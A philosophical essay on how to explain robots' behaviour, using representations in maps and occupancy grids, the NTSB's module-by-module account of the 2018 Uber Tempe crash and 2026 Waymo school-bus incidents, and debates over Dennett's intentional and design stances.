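The stored map clearly meets these conditions, but the thermostat is a harder case. Its designers meant it to bring the room to a set temperature, and it does so on mild and freezing days, with the door open or shut. The shape of its strip correlates with the temperature, and the system relies on that. The strip is unlike a firing pin in these respects, but there is hardly any processing, since the strip either closes a contact or doesn't. Shea's robot at least subtracts, but he thinks that explaining it by representations gains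 only a little, because it isn't very robust. The gain must be even smaller for the strip.

### Content as a gloss

If the thermostat is in direct sunlight, the strip can be warm enough to keep the heating off even though the room is cold. The strip is inaccurate if it represents the temperature of the room, but if it represents its own temperature, it is accurate and the problem is where the thermostat was installed.

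Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, raises the same problem for Shea using an example about frogs. A state in a frog's visual system makes the frog snap its tongue. In the frog's normal surroundings, that state correlates with flies, with food, and with small dark moving things, which raises the question of which one it represents. Shea chooses food, because the frog's task is to get food and this correlation explains its success directly. An explanation in terms of small dark moving things needs the further fact that such things are usually edible. By the same reasoning, the strip represents the temperature of the room.

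Egan accepts that all these correlations are objective, and for that reason denies that the facts alone determine which one gives the content. The explanation by food is simpler given the question asked, but the theorist is the one who prefers simple explanations. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she calls content a *gloss*, an informal description that people add to a causal account for some purpose. She told a reader of the post that "fly" suits an account of the frog's place in its environment, "food" an account of its survival, and "small dark moving thing" an account of how the mechanism works.

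For Egan, the gloss rests on a computation and facts about the normal environment. The planner subtracts one pair of numbers from another, and in this flat those numbers vary with certain positions. She thinks this is enough to explain why the robot usually arrives. Calling one of the pairs "the robot's position" lets us sort the robot's runs into accurate ones and mistakes. The strip and the map can both have content in this sense, and the important difference between them is how much computation there is to describe.

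Shea had foreseen an objection like this and replied that it grants everything he needs and leaves only a dispute about the label "representation". Egan disagrees, arguing that if the correlations and the processing explain success and failure without mentioning content, then content is a convenience, whatever we call it. She holds that the inner structures are real but that their content depends on our purposes, views that Mace and Roskies call "uneasy bedfellows" in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*. The reader of her post objected that even calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" interprets the frog. She answered that we may describe what we want to explain in such terms without using them in the explanation.

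The disagreement matters less for robots than for frogs. Shea allows that an entry in a computer database may represent what its programmer intends, and a robot's programmer has often written down what they intended. An engineer can also check which numbers the robot stored, what the planner did with them and whether they matched the flat. Shea and Egan would both count the results as facts about the robot. So an explanation that cites representations can be wrong about a robot even if Egan is right about content.

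### A map made of probabilities

The map described so far holds definite positions, but many robots use an *occupancy grid*, which divides the floor into small cells and stores the probability that an obstacle occupies each one. Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes developed this kind of map in the 1980s for robots with sonar.

Take a cell in the kitchen doorway. Before any reading, the robot has no information about it, so the cell holds 0.5. Suppose that the sensor reports an obstacle 70 per cent of the time when there is one and 30 per cent of the time when there isn't. A positive reading is then 7/3 times as likely if the cell is occupied as if it is empty. If the readings are independent, each positive one multiplies the odds by that ratio:

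new odds = old odds × 7/3

The odds start at 1 to 1. After one reading they are 7 to 3, a probability of 7/10. After two they are 49 to 9, a probability of 49/58. The planner treats any cell with a probability above 0.8 as blocked.

| Positive readings | Odds of an obstacle | Probability | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | through the doorway |
| 1 | 7 to 3 | 0.70 | through the doorway |
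| 2 | 49 to 9 | 0.84 | another way round |
| 3 | 343 to 27 | 0.93 | another way round |

Only the second reading changes the route. After which reading does the robot believe that there is an obstacle in the doorway?

One could say the robot believes there is an obstacle after the first reading, because an obstacle is then more likely than not, or after the second, because the robot then acts as if there were one. But suppose the motion controller slows the robot down near any cell above 0.6. After one reading the value is 0.70, so the robot approaches the doorway slowly but keeps to its route, and its behaviour doesn't show whether it believes there is an obstacle either.

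Ordinary language can be somewhat more precise than "believes". The owner might say that the robot suspects an obstacle after one reading and is fairly sure after two. This fits the numbers but leaves open where the threshold is and what would change the robot's course.

Suppose the next reading is negative, which multiplies the odds by 3/7. After two positive readings, it lowers the cell from 0.84 to 0.70, and the doorway counts as open again. After three, it lowers the cell from 0.93 to 0.84, and the robot still goes the other way. In both cases, "the robot believes that there is an obstacle in the doorway" was a fair description before the negative reading. Someone who knows the grid and the threshold can predict that this reading will change the robot's route only in the first case.

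Many programs store each cell of the grid as the natural logarithm of the odds that it is occupied, so that they can add where they would otherwise multiply. After one positive reading, that logarithm is about 0.847. The probability after two readings is about 0.845. An engineer who finds 0.85 in memory could therefore mistake a logarithm for a probability, and take the doorway to be blocked when the planner treats it as open. To tell which it is, the engineer has to look at how the program uses the number. If the program adds each new reading to it, and the planner compares it with 1.39 (the logarithm of 4, since a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1), then it is a logarithm.

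This answers part of Cummins's worry that one structure might have several interpretations. The way the program processes the number shows which quantity the number encodes. But Shea and Egan disagree about whether that quantity concerns obstacles, solid surfaces or echoes.

### When is a probability wrong?

If someone has moved a docking station, its map entry is plainly wrong. It is less clear whether the grid is wrong when its doorway cell holds 0.84 and the doorway is empty.

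Suppose a cell in the robot's map holds 0.84, but the space it covers is empty. The cell is wrong if it represents that there is an obstacle, but not necessarily if it represents the probability of one. Among 100 cells that hold 0.84, about 16 should turn out to be empty. If 50 of them are empty, the probabilities are too high.

This can happen when the readings aren't independent. A shiny door frame might send the same misleading echo back twice. The second echo adds no new evidence, so the cell should stay at 0.70, but the program multiplies the odds again and marks the doorway as blocked. The resulting value of 0.84 is too high for the evidence, and would be even if there happened to be a suitcase in the doorway.

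The planner, however, uses only whether the value is above 0.8. When it chooses a route, it treats both 0.84 and 0.93 as "blocked", which is false if the doorway is empty. So the same cell can hold a reasonable estimate given the sensor evidence and still be wrong when used to choose a route. An explanation of a needless detour should state whether it treats the cell as an estimate or as a "blocked" mark. Shea mentions a similar dispute about whether brains encode single quantities or whole probability distributions.

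### Can a "that" clause state a map?

In English, we normally report a belief with a "that" clause, as in "the robot believes that the station is in the kitchen". A map made of a grid of 100 by 100 cells has 10,000 entries, and we could in principle write a clause for each. The result would be tedious to read, but its length alone doesn't show that the map contains something sentences can't express.

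Elisabeth Camp argued in *Thinking with Maps* (2007) that a creature could think with maps instead of sentences. Maps differ from lists of sentences mainly in format. A map of ten places fixes the 45 distances between pairs of them, and moving one place changes nine of those distances at once. Ten sentences giving the places' coordinates would fix the same 45 distances for anyone who can do the geometry.

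Some information is easy to state in a sentence but can't be stored in an ordinary occupancy grid. Suppose a suitcase is in either the left or the right half of the doorway, and the robot can squeeze through the other half. The grid can give each half a 0.5 probability of being blocked. But because it treats the cells as independent, this implies a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that both halves are blocked, when one is always free. A more elaborate program could store the connection between the cells, but it would need more memory and calculation.

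Whether a map expresses a proposition depends partly on what propositions are. Some philosophers, including Robert Stalnaker, identify a proposition with the set of possible situations in which it is true. On that view, a map of definite positions expresses the proposition that the flat is in one of the arrangements that fit the map. A grid of probabilities makes some arrangements more probable than others, rather than simply sorting them into those that fit and those that don't.

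It is more accurate to say that the robot gives a weight of 0.70 to there being an obstacle in the doorway than to put the number inside the clause and say that the robot believes that the probability of an obstacle is 0.70. Being 70 per cent confident of rain differs from being certain that the chance of rain is 70 per cent, because only the second requires a thought about chances. The robot's planner uses the number as a weight, and nothing in the program represents probability itself.

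Shea's theory doesn't require a representation to have the structure of a sentence. He doesn't divide the representations in his simple systems into subject and predicate, and he sets beliefs and desires aside as harder cases. A cell in the grid can therefore be a representation without being a belief, and an engineer can find and correct it without deciding what, if anything, the robot believes.

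## A real failure explained module by module: the 2018 Tempe crash

The docking errors in the earlier examples were imaginary, but investigators had to find out what a real robot's parts had done after a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental driving system. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit her, and the operator in the driver's seat braked only after the impact.

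In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained the car's behaviour by what successive parts of its control system did with the sensor data. The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent more of them and does not assign legal blame. It had unusually good evidence because Uber gave it the values the system recorded during the drive.

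### From sensors to brakes

The car carried a laser scanner (lidar), radars and cameras. A perception stage used their data to detect objects and label each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It also kept a record of each object's past positions, called its *tracking history*.

The next stage predicted the object's path from this history and from a goal that depended on the label. For example, the system normally gave a vehicle the goal of continuing along its lane, but it gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as stationary. A motion planner then compared the predicted paths with the car's own and changed the car's speed or direction if they crossed.

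One rule turned out to matter a great deal. As the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, explains, whenever an object's label changed, the path predictor stopped using its earlier positions. Herzberg's label changed again and again:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Tracking history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle (radar) | first detection | none |
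| 5.2 | 44.6 | other (lidar) | none | standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | dropped | standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | in use | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | dropped at each switch | switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | dropped | standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | in use | along the left lane |
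| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | dropped | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | dropped | in the car's lane |

The car's software never labelled Herzberg a "pedestrian". Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of her predicted paths crossed the car's, because each prediction had her either standing still or staying in the next lane. At 1.5 seconds, the planner planned a path past her on the right, but 0.3 seconds later she had moved too far across for the car to follow it.

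The system now registered an emergency, which triggered a routine called *action suppression*. This routine held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while the software checked the hazard and searched for another path. The software did not alert the operator when this second began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. It did not brake hard because Uber had programmed it to do so only if hard braking would prevent the crash altogether.

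The car had slowed by about 4 mph in the two seconds or so before the alarm because it was due to turn right at the next junction. It would have done the same on an empty road, but someone watching from the pavement might have concluded that it had noticed Herzberg and was being careful.

### If the system had kept the history

Would the car have stopped if the path predictor had kept Herzberg's earlier positions? The NTSB's measurements allow a rough answer. At 5.6 seconds before impact, she was about 3 metres from the median, the strip that divides the road. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left of the two through lanes, which puts her about 6 metres from the median. She had therefore walked 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, or about 1.8 metres per second. At the same speed, 3.9 seconds later she would be here:

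6 + 1.8 × 3.9 ≈ 13 metres from the median

The car's lane ran from about 10 to 14 metres, so a straight line through two of the pedestrian's positions was enough to predict, almost four seconds ahead, that she would be in the lane when the car arrived.

We can't be sure that Uber's software would have drawn that line. At 3.9 seconds it had a little history, but it still predicted that the "vehicle" would drive along the left lane, because the prediction also depended on the object's assumed goal. A longer history might have outweighed the goal. The right label might not have been enough either, because the software did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from their speed, but only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

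Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The company, which was testing its own repair, reported that this version labelled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking early enough to prevent the crash. The new version kept an object's history when the label changed, but it also had other changes, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the history.

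Removing only the one-second delay before braking would probably have helped less than correcting the earlier error in predicting Herzberg's path. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from her and 1.2 seconds from impact. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² per second, so the brakes needed at least 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. On a simple calculation, braking at once within those limits would have reduced the speed at impact from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph.

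The car also had a separate emergency braking system from Volvo, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. With the system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

### What the car believed

A belief-desire explanation of the same seconds might go like this. The car wanted to follow its route without hitting anything. It believed something in the next lane was standing still or would stay in that lane, so it drove on. When it realised they were about to collide, it wanted to make sure this was not a false alarm, and by then it was too late.

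This is a fair summary, and it is much easier to remember than the table. It includes the important fact that the car detected Herzberg in good time but wrongly predicted where she was going, so anyone who accepts it can rule out that the sensors missed her.

It is less reliable about what would have happened in other circumstances. It suggests that the car would have stopped if it had known that Herzberg was a pedestrian, which is uncertain for the reasons above. It also suggests that a car convinced of an imminent crash would brake as hard as it could. Uber's car would not have done so if braking within its limits could not prevent the crash.

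We could add that the car forgot where Herzberg had been each time it changed its mind about what she was. That would be accurate, but hardly anyone would think of it without seeing the recorded data. A human driver who first takes a shape in the road for a car and then for a bicycle still remembers that it was moving to the right.

The belief-desire explanation suggests making the car better at recognising people and teaching it that they cross roads anywhere. Uber did add crossing away from a crosswalk to the goals it could assign to pedestrians. The explanation by modules suggests several further repairs, which Uber also made:

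- The path predictor kept an object's history when its label changed.
- Uber removed action suppression.
- The car braked hard even if that would only soften a crash.
- Braking could build up four times as fast.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on.

Knowing where the fault is doesn't settle how to repair it, though. Driscoll (2019), in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, asked why engineers were so preoccupied with classifying objects. He suggested that, for now, there might be only two kinds of object: those that pose a collision hazard and those a car can safely hit, such as a plastic bag. On this view, Uber should have made braking depend less on the labels, whether or not it kept the history.

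The investigators could locate these faults because Uber's system recorded labels and predicted paths separately. A driving system trained end to end may have no such values to record, and a modular one may not save them. *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports on two crashes in which neither the drivers nor Ford's BlueCruise system braked for stationary vehicles. The NTSB noted that no federal rule requires such systems to record data during a crash.

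### Why Uber chose those settings, and why the operator looked away

The recorded data show that the software held back braking for one second, but not why Uber designed it to. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. It expected the operator to deal with real emergencies. This explanation also appeals to beliefs and desires, but they are those of Uber's engineers.

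Uber also had reasons for switching off Volvo's emergency braking. Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one system's commands over the other's if both sent them. Uber solved both problems after the crash. It is harder to see why the software made no provision for jaywalkers, since Uber trained its operators to watch for them and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

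The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in the last three minutes or so. Her last glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

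The everyday explanation is that she wanted to watch the show and believed the car could manage without her. The NTSB called her behaviour a typical effect of "automation complacency", people's tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, accepts that so many routine trips were bound to reduce her vigilance, but objects that "automation complacency" is a folk-psychological idea that locates the fault in the operator's mind. The objection is a little unfair to the NTSB, which cited experiments on the effect and blamed Uber for not guarding against it.

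Uber had made inattention more likely and harder to catch. In autumn 2017 it reduced the crew from two people to one, partly to run more cars. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber also had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The NTSB did not mention labels or tracking histories in the statement. They explain why the car drove on, but the NTSB also had to explain why a car with those limitations was on a public road at night with nobody watching where it was going.

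### Waymo and the school bus

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, illegally passed a school bus that had stopped to pick up children. The NTSB published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

The school bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Other vehicles then drove past. The car's software sent a remote human agent the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove on, as The Star reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

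In Tempe, the human safeguard sat in the car and had to notice the danger unprompted. In Austin, the software sent the agent a specific question and acted on the answer, much as it might act on a sensor reading. We could draw the agent as one more box in the chain, which takes in a question and returns a wrong answer. That would show where an error occurred, but not why the agent answered no while the lights were flashing. To explain that, we would need to know what the agent could see and how Waymo had organised the work.

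The agent's mistake also can't explain the whole series of incidents. Waymo said in December 2025 that a software issue had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a school bus and then driving on. This explanation is much less detailed than the Tempe timeline, and the results of the attempted fix have so far given little evidence for it. Waymo updated its software in November 2025, but its cars kept passing school buses in Austin, as CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

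In November 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that, according to the regulator, most of the reported incidents happened after the update. Closer scrutiny may account for some of those reports, but if Waymo had found and completely repaired the fault, the incidents should have stopped.

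Another Waymo case shows a clearer difference from Uber's 2018 software. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had come out from behind a tall SUV. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before contact, as Thubron reported in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*. Uber's 2018 software would not have applied its full permitted braking just to soften an unavoidable impact. Waymo added that, according to a peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison does not show which parts of the control system produced the car's performance. The NTSB is still investigating both Waymo cases.

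## Module explanations compared with the intentional and design stances

The NTSB explained the Tempe crash without assuming that Uber's software did what was sensible, so it did not take Dennett's intentional stance. But the software's labels, such as "bicycle", were about what was in the road, so using them to explain the crash seems to go beyond describing a mechanism. Larghi and Datteri argue that laypeople also explain machines in this way, and that such explanations belong to neither the intentional stance nor the design stance. Their main example is a smart speaker that played Bob Dylan's "Visions of Johanna" when a user named John asked for Rihanna's "Umbrella".

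### The case from the smart speaker

Larghi and Datteri take their idea of a mental model from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who described models in physics as sets of assumptions that attribute an inner structure to a system. Such a model only has to be good enough for certain purposes, so a person can use other models of the same system too.

On a belief-desire model, the speaker may have been wrong about what John wanted, or may have believed "Umbrella" was the title of the Dylan song. A bystander might even suppose the speaker has a low opinion of Rihanna and thinks John needs better taste.

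In the module explanation, the speaker stores a recording of John's voice in memory, one module turns the recording into text, and other modules search the web for the song. Either the text was wrong, or it was right and the search returned the wrong song. If the speaker also accepts typed requests, John can find out which by typing his request, which bypasses the transcription. If Dylan plays again, the fault is in the search.

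The belief-desire explanations distinguish these two faults fairly well. A speaker that is wrong about what John wants has probably misheard him, while one that is wrong about a song's title probably has a bad catalogue. The bystander's theory is the only part that doesn't correspond to any of the modules.

Larghi and Datteri's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. John's module model includes states that are about something. The text inside the speaker, for instance, is about the song he asked for.
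2. In Dennett's scheme, only someone who takes the intentional stance ascribes such states, so John is not taking the design stance.
3. The model ascribes no beliefs or desires to the speaker and does not assume that it is rational, so John is not taking the intentional stance either.
4. Dennett defined the design stance by function, but someone can state a module model without purposes, as rules that link inputs to outputs or as the algorithms behind those rules.
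5. The model is still a model of a mind, because it has the same form as cognitive scientists' theories of human minds.

They describe the differences from the design stance as "prima facie" and accept that these differences need more work. They are also cautious about minds, claiming only that if cognition is computation over representations, the speaker in John's model meets at least one of the requirements for cognition.

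### Does the design stance leave out content?

The easiest claim to doubt is that the design stance excludes states that are about something. Dennett's 1971 list of parts for his chess computer included consequence-testers. A consequence-tester has to receive something that stands for a move, or it would have no consequences to test. So one of Dennett's own design-stance descriptions seems to include representations.

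This doesn't settle the matter, because Dennett also treated talk of messages inside a system as provisional, something the theorist must eventually replace. On that view, a design-stance explanation is complete only when the theorist can describe the parts without mentioning what their states are about. Larghi and Datteri could reply that John never reaches that point. He is satisfied with an explanation that mentions a text about a song inside the speaker, and Dennett's three stances don't include a separate one for explanations that stop there.

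Larghi's 2025 conference paper instead counts the folk-cognitivist stance as a form of the design stance. She contrasts it with a non-mentalistic form, which makes no reference to a machine's mind. Research on human-robot interaction has usually treated the non-mentalistic form as the whole design stance. On her scheme, an owner who predicts that pressing the mute button will silence the speaker would be using the non-mentalistic form, while John, with his recordings and texts, uses the folk-cognitivist one.

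This is less of a reversal than it may seem, because in 2024 Larghi and Datteri claimed only that the folk-cognitivist stance "cannot be simply equated" with the design stance as Dennett defined it. It could still be one kind of design stance. If it is, a lack of aboutness can no longer distinguish the design stance in general.

### Can a module go wrong without a purpose?

Suppose we state the transcription module as a rule that maps each pattern of sound to a string of letters. With this rule, we can predict that the same recording will produce the same text again. But John also thinks something went wrong, and nothing in the rule makes one output better than another.

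John could say, without mentioning a purpose, that the text was wrong because it misrepresented his words. Whether his explanation really avoids purposes depends on what gives the text its content. On Shea's theory, content depends on the system's task, so the explanation still relies on a purpose of some kind. Egan would instead let John choose a description of the text that suits what he wants to explain.

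In Cummins's account, a part's function doesn't depend on what anybody meant it to do, so a module model can mention functions without mentioning purposes. Dennett's 1971 notion of function, however, was explicitly relative to purposes. Larghi and Datteri are right that some module models fall outside the design stance on this point, but John's model is a poor example because he is explaining a mistake.

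### Is the text a belief after all?

The claim that John ascribes no beliefs to the speaker also needs some defence. Datteri himself comes close to questioning it in his 2026 article, while criticising the questionnaires that researchers use to study the intentional stance. He considers a robot that "tracks" a girl's hand. To do so, the robot must have an internal representation whose content changes as the hand moves, and it must move its head accordingly. Datteri calls this "dangerously similar" to standing in a functional relationship to a representation with content, which he equates with having a propositional attitude.

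By the same reasoning, a speaker that searches for whatever its text specifies might count as believing that John asked for that song. The best reply is probably that a belief is available for many purposes, while the text may serve only one. Stephen Stich used the term *subdoxastic* for states that help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. He distinguished them from beliefs partly because they are largely cut off from the rest of a person's reasoning.

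How well this reply works depends on what the speaker can do with the text. If only the search module can use it, calling it a belief adds little. But if the speaker can also answer "What did I just ask for?", suggest similar songs, and remember the request next week, the text functions much more like a belief, even though John's explanation of the wrong song might be exactly the same. So a module model need not ascribe beliefs, but the states in it may turn out to function as beliefs.

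### Mental states without rationality

Larghi and Datteri treat beliefs, desires and rationality as going together. In his 2026 article, however, Datteri argues that an observer can ascribe mental states to a robot without considering it rational, or consider it rational without ascribing mental states to it.

Observers may agree about what the vacuum cleaner believes and wants when it turns towards the kitchen, but connect these states to its behaviour by different rules. Datteri considers several:

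- **Most rational action.** The robot does the most rational thing, given its beliefs and desires. This is the rule of the intentional stance.
- **Least rational action.** The robot does the least rational thing, given its beliefs and desires.
- **The room rule.** If the robot wants to recharge and believes that the station is in room X, it turns towards room X.
- **A valid inference.** If the robot believes *a* and believes that if *a* then *b*, it comes to believe *b*.
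- **A fallacious inference.** If the robot believes *b* and believes that if *a* then *b*, it comes to believe *a*.

Suppose a robot believes that today is Friday and that if today is Friday, today is laundry day. Using the valid rule, we predict that it will come to believe that today is laundry day. Logicians regard this inference as a model of good reasoning, but an observer who has never heard of logic would make the same prediction. Datteri adds that the prediction would be the same even if the inference were "the hallmark of irrationality".

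When it is laundry day, the robot uses the fallacious rule to conclude that it is Friday, even though the household may do laundry on Tuesdays too. Nobody would use this rule to show that a robot is sensible, but an observer can still use it to predict what the robot will do.

For example, suppose the vacuum cleaner believes that if it is in the kitchen, the floor is tiled, and someone carries it into a tiled bathroom. An observer who uses the fallacious rule predicts that the robot will conclude it is in the kitchen and look for its station there. An observer who expects the robot to be rational may predict that it will check for other signs first.

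A defender of Dennett could reply that the robot may believe that *only* the kitchen is tiled, in which case its reasoning is valid and its mistake is a false belief. We could try to test this by telling the robot that it is in the bathroom. If it has that belief, it should expect a floor without tiles. But this test assumes that the robot would draw that conclusion, which is again an assumption about how well it reasons.

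So we may have to assume something about a robot's reasoning to decide exactly what it believes. This is a weaker objection to Datteri's claim than it might seem, because the claim is about observers, who can consider the bathroom robot a bad reasoner and predict its behaviour on that basis. He takes no side in the older debate about whether folk psychology as a whole rests on an assumption of rationality.

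### Rationality without mental states

Datteri uses *rational analysis*, a method that the psychologist John Anderson described in 1991, for the other half of the argument. The theorist specifies a system's goals, describes the environment as the system can detect it, and makes minimal assumptions about how much the system can compute. The theorist then derives the best behaviour from these and compares it with what the system does. A goal here need not be a desire. Keeping a room at a certain temperature can be a thermostat's goal even if the thermostat doesn't want anything.

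The method works for the vacuum cleaner too. Suppose the robot uses half a per cent of its charge per metre, no spot in the flat is more than 20 metres' drive from the station, and the robot can't work out its distance from the station while cleaning. To be sure of getting back, it must set off with at least 20 × 0.5 = 10 per cent left, plus some extra for detours. We can therefore predict that a well-adapted robot will stop cleaning at somewhat above 10 per cent. The 15 per cent threshold in the earlier example fits this prediction.

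If the robot could keep track of its distance, it would do better to wait longer when close to home. At 4 metres it would need only 2 per cent plus the margin. The prediction depends on what the robot can compute. Some of Anderson's critics objected that theorists can't set such limits without considering internal mechanisms, but the observer can still accept a limit without supposing that the robot believes or wants anything.

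### Datteri's mentalistic design stance

Datteri suggests that an observer who relies on the room rule may be taking "a kind of mentalistic design stance" that Dennett did not explicitly discuss. The observer is not taking the intentional stance, since the rule works without any assumption of rationality. But it isn't a rule of physics either, and it mentions beliefs and desires, which Dennett reserved for the intentional stance. Nobody has yet shown that laypeople take this mentalistic design stance, but Datteri thinks they might well do so, because they know that robots are designed machines that follow regular patterns and may also suppose that robots have information and goals.

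This stance differs from the folk-cognitivist stance, though the two are easy to confuse because both are mentalistic and Larghi now counts the folk-cognitivist stance as a form of the design stance. Datteri's rules are about what the whole robot believes and wants and needn't divide it into parts, whereas John explains the wrong song by dividing the speaker into parts, without mentioning what it wants.

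| Way of explaining | Ascribes states about something | Ascribes beliefs and desires | Assumes rationality | Divides the system into parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Datteri's mentalistic design stance | yes | yes | no | not necessarily |
| Folk-cognitivist stance | yes | no | no | yes |
| Anderson's rational analysis | not necessarily | no | yes, about behaviour | not necessarily |
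| Design stance, as Larghi and Datteri first read it | no | no | no | often |

Real explanations often don't fit the table neatly. The website of the RobotiCSS Lab, Datteri's research group in Milan, describes folk cognitive science as attributing "internal maps, mental algorithms and cognitive processes" to robots. An owner who says only that the vacuum cleaner has a map of the flat attributes a representation to it without naming any modules. Larghi and Datteri (2024), in *How people understand robots' mind*, therefore distinguish several sub-categories of folk-cognitivism.

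### Dennett's sub-personal psychology

Besides his three stances, Dennett distinguished in 1969 between explanations of what a person does and explanations at the *sub-personal* level, the level of brains and nervous systems. Scientists working at that level often use psychological words. According to an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), they may describe a subsystem as rehearsing or discriminating, but they ascribe these capacities to the component and not directly to the person.

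In *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* (1981), Dennett argued that folk psychology mixed two projects and proposed to separate them. *Intentional system theory* would treat the person as a black box and predict what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do. *Sub-personal cognitive psychology* would explain how the machinery inside makes the person behave like such an agent. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Daniel C. Dennet's Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, describes this as a reduction in two stages, from folk psychology to intentional system theory and from there to sub-personal psychology.

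Dennett thought it was hard to explain how people mostly do what the meaning of their brain signals calls for, when a brain can respond only to the signals' physical features. The same problem arises for the smart speaker, whose circuits respond to voltages and not to songs. To explain how it usually plays the right song anyway, we need something like John's chain of modules. On this view, the chain is compatible with the belief-desire explanation, because it shows how the speaker behaves as that explanation predicts.

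In *True Believers*, Dennett also held that an internal feature can be a representation only because it helps regulate the behaviour of an intentional system. If so, John can treat the text as a representation only if he could also explain the speaker's behaviour, at least in outline, by beliefs and desires. Larghi and Datteri need not accept this. On Shea's theory, for instance, a state can be a representation because the system uses it to perform a task, whether or not anyone could usefully ascribe beliefs to the system.

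### Is the transcription module a small intentional system?

Dennett treated the parts of a system, or homunculi, as intentional systems simpler than the whole, until the analysis reached parts so simple that a machine could replace them. This suggests that John is taking the intentional stance after all, but towards parts of the speaker instead of the whole speaker.

Sometimes people do predict a module in that way. Suppose that the sound in the recording fits "Rihanna" twice as well as "Johanna", but that this household has asked for the Dylan song three times as often as for Rihanna. A sensible listener who weighed both facts would put the odds at

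(1 × 3) to (2 × 1) = 3 to 2

in favour of "Johanna". An observer who knows about the household's past requests can therefore predict the mistake by asking what a sensible listener would conclude, without knowing how the module works.

An engineer could make the same prediction by reading the program and doing the multiplication. But if the programmer forgot to include past requests, the module prefers "Rihanna" by 2 to 1 and John hears "Umbrella". The engineer predicts this correctly, while the observer who relied on what a sensible listener would do does not.

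Both divide the speaker into the same modules and agree about what the text represents, but only one assumes that the transcription module is rational. We can therefore explain a machine by its modules with or without taking the intentional stance towards them.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives a reason not to adopt the intentional stance too readily. One simple mechanism already explains everything a thermostat does, even though we can say that it closes its switch because it wants the room warmer. An animal, by contrast, may seek food in many ways, in response to different sensations, and a physiologist might find nothing else that these cases have in common. Saying that the animal wants food then connects facts that would otherwise look unrelated. By this standard, there is little reason to attribute wants to a transcription module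 that performs the same calculation on every recording, and slightly more reason to attribute them to a whole speaker that plays songs, sets alarms and answers questions.

### Newell's knowledge level and symbol level

Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, reached a similar division through computer engineering. Engineers can describe the same computer at several levels, including its circuits, its logic and its program. In *The Knowledge Level* (1982), Newell called the program level the *symbol level* and argued that another level lies above it.

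At the *knowledge level*, a system is an agent with a body, goals, possible actions and knowledge. Newell connected these with a principle of rationality: an agent will select an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. This level leaves out how the agent stores its knowledge or works out what to do. Representations and the processes that use them belong to the symbol level.

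Newell insisted that the knowledge level predicts behaviour only incompletely, partly because several actions may lead to the same goal. If the speaker can find both a studio and a live recording of "Umbrella", either will satisfy John's request, so the principle selects both. The order in which the search module lists its results, a fact about the symbol level, may determine which one he hears.

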